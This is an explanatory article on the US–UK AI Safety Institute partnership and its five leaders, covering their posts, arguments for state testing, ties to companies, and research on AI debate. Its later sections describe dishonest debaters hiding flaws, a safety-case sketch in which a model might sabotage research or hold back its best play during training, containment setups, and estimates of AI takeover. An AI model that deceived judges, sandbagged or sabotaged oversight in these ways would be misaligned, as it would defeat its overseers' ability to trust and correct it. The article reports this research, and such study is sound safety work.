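# The leaders of the US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership

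## The partnership and the posts its leaders held

The US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership began on 1 April 2024, when the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, a statement of intent that is not legally binding. They agreed that their AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies only a few months old, would test advanced AI models together. Five people led much of the work that followed. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US institute, and Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety. At the UK institute, Ian Hogarth was chair, Geoffrey Irving was a research director and later chief scientist, and Jade Leung was chief technology officer.

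The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the initials AISI. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### Two institutes in one month

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million in funding. In June 2023 the government appointed Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which other products can run.) Ministers based the taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and promised it similar freedom to act, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, of May 2024, that the technology department had one AI researcher when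 he arrived.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reports that, as a result, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, then put the Taskforce, a team that could start this testing, on a longer-term footing as the UK AI Safety Institute, with a larger mission.

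President Biden's executive order on AI gave the Department of Commerce tasks to carry out. The administration established the American institute to support that work, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The two governments announced both institutes in November 2023 and said then that they meant to work together.

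Neither institute was a regulator, and both needed a developer's consent to access an unreleased model. They focused mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or of how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are protections meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before public release, with access provided by the developer.

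In February 2024 Hogarth set out four areas for British testing. The institute would examine misuse, starting with chemical and biological work and cyberattacks; the effect of AI on individuals and society; how far models could act on their own, for example by copying themselves or deceiving people; and how well their safeguards stood up to attack.

Britain was further along at this point. Hogarth reported on 5 February 2024 that the British institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing. The American institute got its first director two days later.

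### What the two governments signed

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed the memorandum, as Donelan told MPs in her statement of 16 April, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). None of the five leaders signed it. On the day of the signing, only Kelly and Hogarth held the posts in which they would take part in the partnership. Irving was due to start that month, Christiano was appointed two weeks later, and Leung, already on the staff, became chief technology officer in May.

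A summary of the terms appeared the next day as the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the methods, the infrastructure and the procedures;
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model;
- do technical research on AI safety together;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

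The summary gives a number only for joint testing, and it requires only one exercise, on a publicly available model. It contains no deadline or budget and does not mention unreleased models, so the pre-deployment tests that the institutes ran later in 2024 went further than the published terms required. The institutes agreed only to explore staff exchanges. The limit on information sharing could matter because a developer that gave one institute early access to a model might restrict what that institute passed on to the other.

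The shared approach to evaluations was probably the most demanding item. A model's score depends on how testers phrase the questions, which tools they let the model use and how many attempts they allow, so two competent teams can get different scores for the same model. Testers can make a new model's score easier to interpret by running the same tests on an existing model for comparison, but this helps only if they test both models the same way. That is a good reason for two institutes to agree on methods before they compare results.

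The partnership's published terms are looser than Donelan's and Hogarth's accounts of it suggest. Donelan told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches, and Hogarth wrote in May that the memorandum had "soldered together" the two bodies. The terms left nearly all the practical decisions to the people who ran the institutes, so it matters who they were and what each was in charge of.

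The two governments also planned similar partnerships with other countries and joint work on international standards for safety testing. By May 2024 Britain had announced a partnership with Canada's institute and a San Francisco office meant partly to help it work more closely with the Americans.

The partnership's active phase began with the memorandum in April 2024 and ended with two events in February 2025. Kelly, the US institute's first director, left on 5 February, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under President Trump open. On 14 February, the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Neither event formally ended the memorandum.

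### Chair, director and technical lead

| Leader | Post in the active phase | Dates | Duties | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AISI | 7 February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Managing the institute; coordinating with the rest of government | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US AISI | From 16 April 2024; end date not established | Designing and running tests of frontier models, chiefly for national security risks; advice on reducing those risks | Head of AI safety, US AISI (official profile of April 2024) |
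| Ian Hogarth | Chair, UK AISI | From June 2023, at first as chair of the Taskforce; listed terms to 9 December 2025 | Recruiting senior researchers; reporting in public on progress | Chair, UK AISI (institute's website, mid-2026) |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, UK AISI | Announced 5 February 2024; started April 2024; left by June 2026 | Technical research and advice on policy | Cofounder and chief scientist, Resolution |
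| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AISI | Joined October 2023; in this post from May 2024 to September 2026 | Building the technical research capability and programme of work | Vice-chair, UK AISI, and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce |

A director ran each institute. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been an economic adviser to the President and had worked on the domestic parts of the executive order. Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates her appointment to 7 February 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce made her responsible for managing and overseeing the whole institute and for coordinating with AI policy elsewhere in government.

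Her British counterpart was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had led the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office. He was the founding director of UK AISI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's profile *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, and he held the post throughout the active phase. Accounts that pair Kelly with Hogarth as the public faces of the two institutes can easily omit him.

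Hogarth, by contrast, was a direct appointee of the technology secretary, as DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* shows. He remained a partner in the investment firm Plural, under an agreement that dealt with his holdings in AI companies. He and Nitarshan Rajkumar, Donelan's AI adviser, did the Taskforce's early hiring themselves, and his progress reports are among the fullest public accounts of the institute's work in its first year.

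The other three leaders were technical leads, who work out what to test, how to test it, and what conclusions the results support. Christiano had the most specific brief of the three. He was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that bear on national security, and to advise on reducing the risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests, and had started a project on outside testing of frontier models that later became part of the research organisation METR. Earlier, at OpenAI, he did pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.

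Christiano was head of AI safety at the US institute but never directed it. According to the announcement of his appointment, he joined a leadership team that Kelly already led. Some introductions wrongly call him the head of the institute, an easy mistake because the titles are so similar.

The American side had another technical lead besides him. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had been at the institute since February. She had led the development of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and her duties at the institute also included evaluations of advanced language models. Her job description overlaps with his, so it is impossible to tell from the descriptions alone which of them shaped a given test.

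On the British side, Leung had the broader technical post. She led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the institute in October 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute and with helping to build its research programme.

Irving was at first one of three research directors, alongside the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield and the computer scientist Yarin Gal. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and much of his earlier work dealt with scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that about 80 per cent of his technical advising was initially on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated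 use. This shifted over time until about 80 per cent was spread across most of the institute's research teams. He also worked on policy from the start, and in his first few days helped to get the technical wording right in the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

The date Irving became chief scientist is less certain. The institute's May 2024 report still lists him as a research director. *Why I joined AISI* introduces him as chief scientist of the institute under its old name, so he was promoted before it was renamed in February 2025. In the essay, he writes that he took the government job "this year", which suggests 2024.

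On the American side, Mark Latonero became head of international engagement in the same announcement that named Christiano. His job was to expand partnerships with counterpart institutes and work towards common approaches to testing. His published job description comes closer to describing the partnership with Britain than any of the others, including those of the five leaders.

### Where they are now

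Kelly is head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Irving left government to start a non-profit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and planned to stay on at the institute as an adviser. The non-profit launched as Sequent and soon became Resolution. He was its cofounder and chief scientist by 29 June 2026, when Reed says they recorded their interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

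Hogarth's position is less clear. His last listed term as chair ended on 9 December 2025, yet the AI Security Institute's website still named him as chair in mid-2026. The most likely explanation is that his term was extended after DSIT last updated its list of his terms in February 2025. For Christiano, the official NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), dates from the day after his appointment and was last updated on 29 April 2024. It confirms what he was hired to do but not how long he stayed.

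Leung is the only one of the five who has clearly moved into a new post within the partnership's institutions. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she split her time between Downing Street and the institute. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time jobs to become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government that is unrelated to Hogarth's original taskforce. Ilott now leads the new unit, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

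Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded Ilott at the British institute in late 2025 as interim director. Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). As Sunak's adviser on AI, de Zoete had led the British work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

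## Elizabeth Kelly and Ian Hogarth on government testing of AI models

As director and chair, Kelly and Hogarth had to explain in public why a government should test AI models when the companies that built them already did. Both thought companies should not be the only judges of their products. But Kelly presented safety as a way to speed up innovation, while Hogarth joined the government after warning that the companies were moving too fast.

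### Kelly's case for a testing body without powers

In July 2024, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed Kelly. He mentioned an open letter that had called for a pause in AI research and asked what she would say to people who thought safety meant slowing down. "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," she replied, according to the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She also argued that companies had good reason to cooperate, because a serious failure could become one of the biggest obstacles to innovation.

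Allen asked why, in that case, the government should not leave safety to the companies. Kelly answered that the stakes were high and AI was developing very quickly. She said laboratories, research institutes and non-profits were putting out different standards, and the field needed a single best one. She also said the government had expertise to offer, since defence and intelligence agencies knew about cyberattacks and the departments of health, energy and homeland security knew about biological risks.

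The point about expertise fills a gap in Kelly's argument. If customers want safe products, companies have a reason to fix the faults that customers notice. But the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker, so the market gives companies less reason to prevent these harms. The case for state testing is strongest here, and Kelly called protecting national security and public safety "a pretty core government function".

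The institute Kelly wanted had no power to compel anyone. "We are not a regulator, we are a voluntary organization," she said in August 2024 at an event of the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum on AI policy. It would test models, do research and write guidance, a combination she admitted was unusual for a government body. She wanted to combine them because the science was unsettled. Even developers could not always explain why a model produced a given output, so testers needed research to know what to look for, and the guidance had to change as results came in.

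The institute's draft guidance on misuse, published a few days before the CSIS interview, suggests how this could work without legal force. It had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, which developers were free to ignore. But Kelly agreed with Allen that a bank's technology chief could ask a supplier whether it followed the guidance. She added that the US government was also a potential buyer.

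Kelly did not want her institute to rely on the computing threshold in President Biden's executive order when choosing which models to test. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and to report the results of their own safety tests. Most models on the market in mid-2024 had needed no more than about 10²⁵, a tenth as many. Kelly's institute would look at any model with a substantial increase in capabilities, because smaller and more efficient models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were also improving. Her criterion reflects risk more closely but is harder to apply, because a company can estimate a model's training computation in advance, while testers have to examine the model, at least briefly, to find out whether its capabilities are new.

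### Common measurements across the network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. Allen illustrated its purpose to Kelly with a hypothetical case in which the EU required a model to score ten on a safety scale and the United States required only five. The two would still need to agree on what those scores meant, or American companies would have to satisfy a different system of measurement in each country. Kelly called such agreement "one of the outcomes that we want to see".

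Common measurements would let a regulator such as the EU's AI Office and a voluntary body such as Kelly's run the same test and draw different conclusions from it. Kelly spoke more ambitiously of "global alignment on what safety should look like", which could include the acceptable level of risk as well as how to measure it. She cited aviation as a precedent, where other countries had adopted safety requirements heavily influenced by the United States, though she conceded that her institute issued only guidance.

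She wanted the network to be decentralised and technical, a way to "bring the nerds together", as she joked. She wanted members to build on each other's work, citing Singapore's on detecting AI-generated content, Canada's on reducing risks and Britain's on evaluations. For the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, she planned to bring together the institutes' technical experts to discuss benchmarks, model capabilities and ways to reduce risk. She also wanted academics, companies and civil society there, and she expected the meeting to feed into the Paris AI summit of February 2025. She saw room for joint tests, especially of open-source models, which anyone can download, so the institutes would not need the developers' permission to test them.

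Hogarth wanted a network too, writing in the AI Security Institute's May 2024 report that it would spread the work more efficiently and make it easier for AI companies to deal with many governments. Political support was less steady than the technical case. At the Paris summit, the American and British governments declined to sign the declaration, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

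### Hogarth's case for expertise inside the state

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies before he joined the government. He told TIME (*Ian Hogarth*, 2023) that spending time with their leaders taught him things about the technology's direction that "just weren't really visible in any public setting". This made him uncomfortable, and in April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times that called for slowing the race towards "God-like AI". He wrote that, in the worst case, the race could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Two months later the British government appointed him to chair its taskforce.

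In office, Hogarth argued more narrowly that a neutral third party had to develop the tests. Otherwise, he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". Sunak made the same point at the Bletchley summit, according to TIME. A neutral tester also needs staff who understand the models. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth replied that this "cannot be true" if society was to cope with the pace of progress.

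He therefore judged the Taskforce by the people it hired. He counted its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three when he arrived in June 2023 to 50 by early September, 150 by the end of October and 168 in January 2024. In his *Third progress report* (2024), he also set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year, up from 23. The number passed 30 in May, and the AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff. These figures are good evidence that Hogarth and his colleagues could recruit, but they do not measure how good the tests were.

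Hogarth told TIME that Britain could not match companies that were spending $100 million on a single training run. But safety research needed much less capital, so a government could contribute to it without building its own frontier model. He also told TIME that lower salaries had not put off many strong researchers. Later, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* of October 2023, he called persuading leading researchers to join the government "the hardest challenge" so far. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote.

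The British institute's San Francisco office brought its staff closer to the Americans and gave it a way to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic. Kelly had already chosen San Francisco for an office of her own. About half of her team worked there, and before she got the job she had told Raimondo that she wanted an office in the city.

### Agreement on method, disagreement about speed

Both leaders described their institute as a start-up inside government, meaning that it would hire from industry, publish early versions of its work and revise them often. Kelly had helped to build and sell a financial technology company, and Hogarth had founded the music start-up Songkick. Hogarth likened his progress reports to the updates that start-ups send their investors. Unlike a start-up, however, the Taskforce had to follow its department's spending controls and conflict-of-interest policy.

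Their stated views differed most on speed. Kelly argued that safety and rapid progress supported each other, while Hogarth argued in his essay that the race itself was the danger. If he was right, Kelly's argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because if testing leads people to trust AI and buy more of it, the extra revenue can pay for the next, larger model. Kelly would probably answer that companies were going to build those models anyway. She told Allen that governments should put far more resources into safety so that it could keep up.

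Hogarth did not argue for slowing down in his official reports. In May 2024 he wrote, under the heading "Optimism and empiricism", that premature or excessively broad regulation could damage innovation. This position was closer to Kelly's than to the one in his own essay, but he was summarising the Sunak government's strategy, so it is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind.

When the government renamed his institute in February 2025, Hogarth said its focus "from the start has been on security", as Meyer reported. That fairly describes its priorities, since the examples he gave in his first report were cyberattacks and biological threats. But he had also made AI's effects on society one of the institute's four areas of testing, and the government now said the institute would not focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, warned that the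 narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed.

### Access that depends on consent

A weakness in both positions is that a tester who needs a company's permission is not fully independent of it. At the August event, the host suggested to Kelly that she was both the industry's partner and its watchdog. "I wouldn't quite put it that way," Kelly replied, and spoke instead of a shared interest in safe systems.

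Britain's early experience shows how vague a voluntary promise can be. In June 2023, according to the UK government, AI companies promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Two months later, Hogarth declined to give TIME details of the access he had secured.

The American institute signed written agreements for access to companies' models. On 12 August 2024 Kelly said she was negotiating with all the leading companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 29 August the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic only. Kelly called the agreements "just the start". Each one set out a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest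 safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with its British partners. NIST did not announce any requirement for the companies to act on those suggestions, or any power for the institute to delay a release.

Her best reply to the objection is that outside researchers and customers could apply the pressure that her institute could not, if developers published more about their tests. She can now also reply that the voluntary agreements outlasted the compulsory reporting rule in Biden's executive order. Officials were still working out the rule's details in July 2024, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In May 2026 CAISI, the renamed American institute, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

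The objection still has force. Neither announcement included Meta. According to MeriTalk, CAISI had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, so the terms depend on the administration in office as well as on the companies. Kelly wanted Congress to establish the institute permanently in law, and in the summer of 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell to do so. This would have made the institute harder to close, but would not by itself have given it a right to access any company's model.

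### The leaders' ties to the companies

All five leaders have had ties to AI companies, and three, Christiano, Irving and Leung, once led teams at OpenAI, whose models the institutes later tested. Christiano worked there from 2017 to 2021, and Leung's work there included the regulation of frontier AI. Irving had also worked at Google Brain, and he joined the British institute from Google DeepMind. The main defence of these appointments is that few people outside the companies had the experience the institutes needed. In 2023 companies did most of the safety research on frontier models and kept the most powerful ones to themselves.

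Hogarth's ties were financial, and he gave up most of them. Officials judged that four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI, according to DSIT. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a Taskforce partner that DSIT considered out of scope. He sold at the prices of June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from later changes in the companies' value. He was unpaid, and he agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. He remained a partner at Plural but agreed to take no part in its decisions on companies within the institute's scope. These terms are strict, but they deal with money better than with friendships and loyalties.

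Kelly's tie, by contrast, came after her government role. She joined Anthropic in March 2025, the month after she left the institute, according to The Daily Beast. Kelly (2025) confirmed the move in *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity*, an article for Fortune. Anthropic was one of the two companies that had signed testing agreements with her institute seven months before she joined. She describes her work there as helping non-profits use AI, which has little to do with model testing. Nothing in the published terms suggests that she favoured Anthropic, since NIST described the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements in the same words. But selling shares and stepping back from decisions only deal with the interests an official already has, and are little help when the official's next employer may be one of the companies under test.

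In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, while still working for CAISI as a senior technical adviser. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described his government job in the past tense and put him on the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit. According to the Foundation, however, he sits on its own board and that board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI, but is only a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

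At CAISI he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. The ban on evaluations makes sense, because someone who helps oversee OpenAI should not see confidential test results from its rivals. It also means that he can no longer do the work the Commerce Department hired him for in 2024, which was to design and run tests of frontier models.

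## Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung on what tests can show

Before he took up model testing, Christiano did much of his research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Irving worked on it with him at OpenAI. Both men therefore came to government asking whether a very capable model would do what people want, which a capability test does not answer. Leung has emphasized measurement more in her public statements.

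### Training models by having them argue

Christiano and Irving both worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and told 80,000 Hours that Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried the method on language that summer without success. Irving later helped to establish it at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Resolution. The method works when people can recognise good behaviour, even if they could not produce it themselves. But if an answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice, training rewards the answer anyway.

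In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, proposed having a second model look for the flaw. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which model gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and both models improve by playing it many times. After training, users need only the opening answers.

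The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob replies with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks, a claim the judge can check. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong players chose, not every argument for and against each place.

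"AI safety via debate" argues that honesty should win the debate game because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper calls this its central claim and says that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

They also gave a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one model gives this judge an answer, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. If two models debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class is probably far larger, since it includes every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

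Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are in a huge range and how many of them are in its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. A range of a billion numbers takes only about 30 rounds.

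In the paper's one experiment, two agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The result is encouraging, but the agents could not lie about the pixels they chose to reveal, which made the task easier than a real debate in one important way.

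### Flaws that neither side can find

The mathematical result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update*, by Elizabeth Barnes (whom Irving had recruited to OpenAI) and Christiano, describes experiments in which the debaters and judges were people, mostly working on physics questions. Barnes and her colleagues found several ways for debaters to cheat and changed the rules to stop them. For example, they added a form of cross-examination so that a debater could not make an ambiguous statement and later choose its most convenient meaning.

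They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find. The honest debater can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct long argument, so the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number known to have prime factors but too large to factor in practice. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and says no factor lies below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge might learn that factoring is unusually hard, but they thought they could build less obvious versions for all the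 physics questions they had studied.

The problem, which Christiano helped to find, is the most serious known weakness in debate, a method he also helped to invent. When computing power is limited, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify themselves. In complexity theory this corresponds to the class MA, roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly using some random choices. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions lay outside these limits.

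Irving has since worked on two repairs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

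In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each of these is to be true. Alice must then choose a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If her argument hides a flaw that neither can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The person making the argument, rather than the critic, now has to find the error. The paper proves that Bob can play this way without using much more computation than Alice.

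An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is fragile. If it depends on 100 independent steps all being true, and Bob gives each step a 99 per cent probability instead of 100, the probability that they all hold falls to about 37 per cent. The proof therefore requires a "stable" argument, one that small changes in these probabilities do not overturn. Where no stable argument exists, the judge rejects a true claim, which makes the method less useful but does not lead the judge to accept a false one.

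The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, but Irving still considers the matter open. He told 80,000 Hours in June 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem," and he expected it to affect any method in which AI systems help to supervise stronger ones.

Other researchers have looked at the human side of debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises a serious objection, because better debate rules cannot help much if judges systematically prefer the wrong answer. Government interest in the method has also spread beyond Britain. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

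### From debate to a safety case

When Irving was considering the British job, most of the institute's technical work was evaluations. In his essay on joining, he recalls asking what he would do there if others already had those covered. Someone asked him what he thought, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. The safety cases he then worked on dealt with loss of control, the risk that people could no longer control an AI system.

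*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-authored, works through one such argument. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research and worries that the model might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. One copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code. Another does experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a report, then the developers reset the data centre.

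To argue that this arrangement is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

- training has brought the model close to the best possible play in a debate game;
- a model that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases;
- further training during use keeps that share below a set limit;
- errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

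According to Buhl and colleagues, this was the first detailed sketch to rest mainly on theory about training rather than on evaluation results. A good test score would not establish even the first claim. A model might avoid certain winning strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and its developers could mistake the result for its best play. Buhl and colleagues had several ideas for ruling this out but no proven method.

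They acknowledged that debate had improved judges' accuracy in experiments where the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not in experiments with little or no such gap. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of research for departing from the engineering practice it borrows. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides the reduction of hazards throughout a system's life. The paper argues that AI alignment researchers tend to write theirs after development, to justify releasing a finished model. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which also prescribes how to train the model and keep training it during use.

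Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, raised a more basic objection at a conference in August 2026. He told Irving that he thought aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). His own hopes are modest, though. The founders of Resolution wrote that they knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed, so they are pursuing several at once.

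### Christiano's appointment and his estimates of risk

Christiano's job in government was to test for capabilities that matter to national security, a much narrower task than this research. The reported opposition to his appointment was about his beliefs.

In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing two anonymous sources, reported that NIST employees were outraged at the prospect of Christiano's appointment and that some had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. A month later Ars Technica described the opposition as "rumors" and referred to the same report, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, so its article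 adds no independent confirmation. The two sources' accounts suggest that some people objected but don't show how many.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice, telling VentureBeat that President Biden's executive order had given the institute work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". This is a good answer to doubts about Christiano's competence, but it does not address the worry about his objectivity, which would depend on whether other people could check his tests.

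Ars Technica also wrote that Christiano was known for predicting a 50 per cent chance that AI development would end in "doom". In a 2023 blog post, he gave separate estimates for several outcomes that this word could cover. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, made up of 15 per cent for systems that humans build and 7 per cent for smarter systems that AI builds later. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with takeover accounting for 11 of those 20 percentage points. His highest figure, 46 per cent, was for humanity somehow irreversibly damaging its future within the same ten years.

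The press figure is close to the last of these, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast of human extinction, to which he gave a much lower probability. Christiano warned that his numbers were rough guesses and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. He wrote that only the 15 per cent figure had much to do with his day job.

He has since become more worried about the near term. In November 2026, two months after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if companies went ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

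The new figure is lower than the 22 per cent from 2023, but it covers a single year, while the earlier one had no time limit. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his estimates for full-speed development imply a more than 30 per cent chance that a superintelligent system, once built, would take over.

Christiano, who worked on the American government's tests, told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for anyone to notice when things began to go wrong, or to respond. He also thought that no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

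### Leung's case for measurement

Leung has argued for government testing mainly in the institute's own publications. In November 2024, she and Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, wrote that "AI safety isn't sci-fi". They argued that if people feared AI would help with cyberattacks, manipulate populations or resist human control, the risk should be measured. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung said the aim was to give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene.

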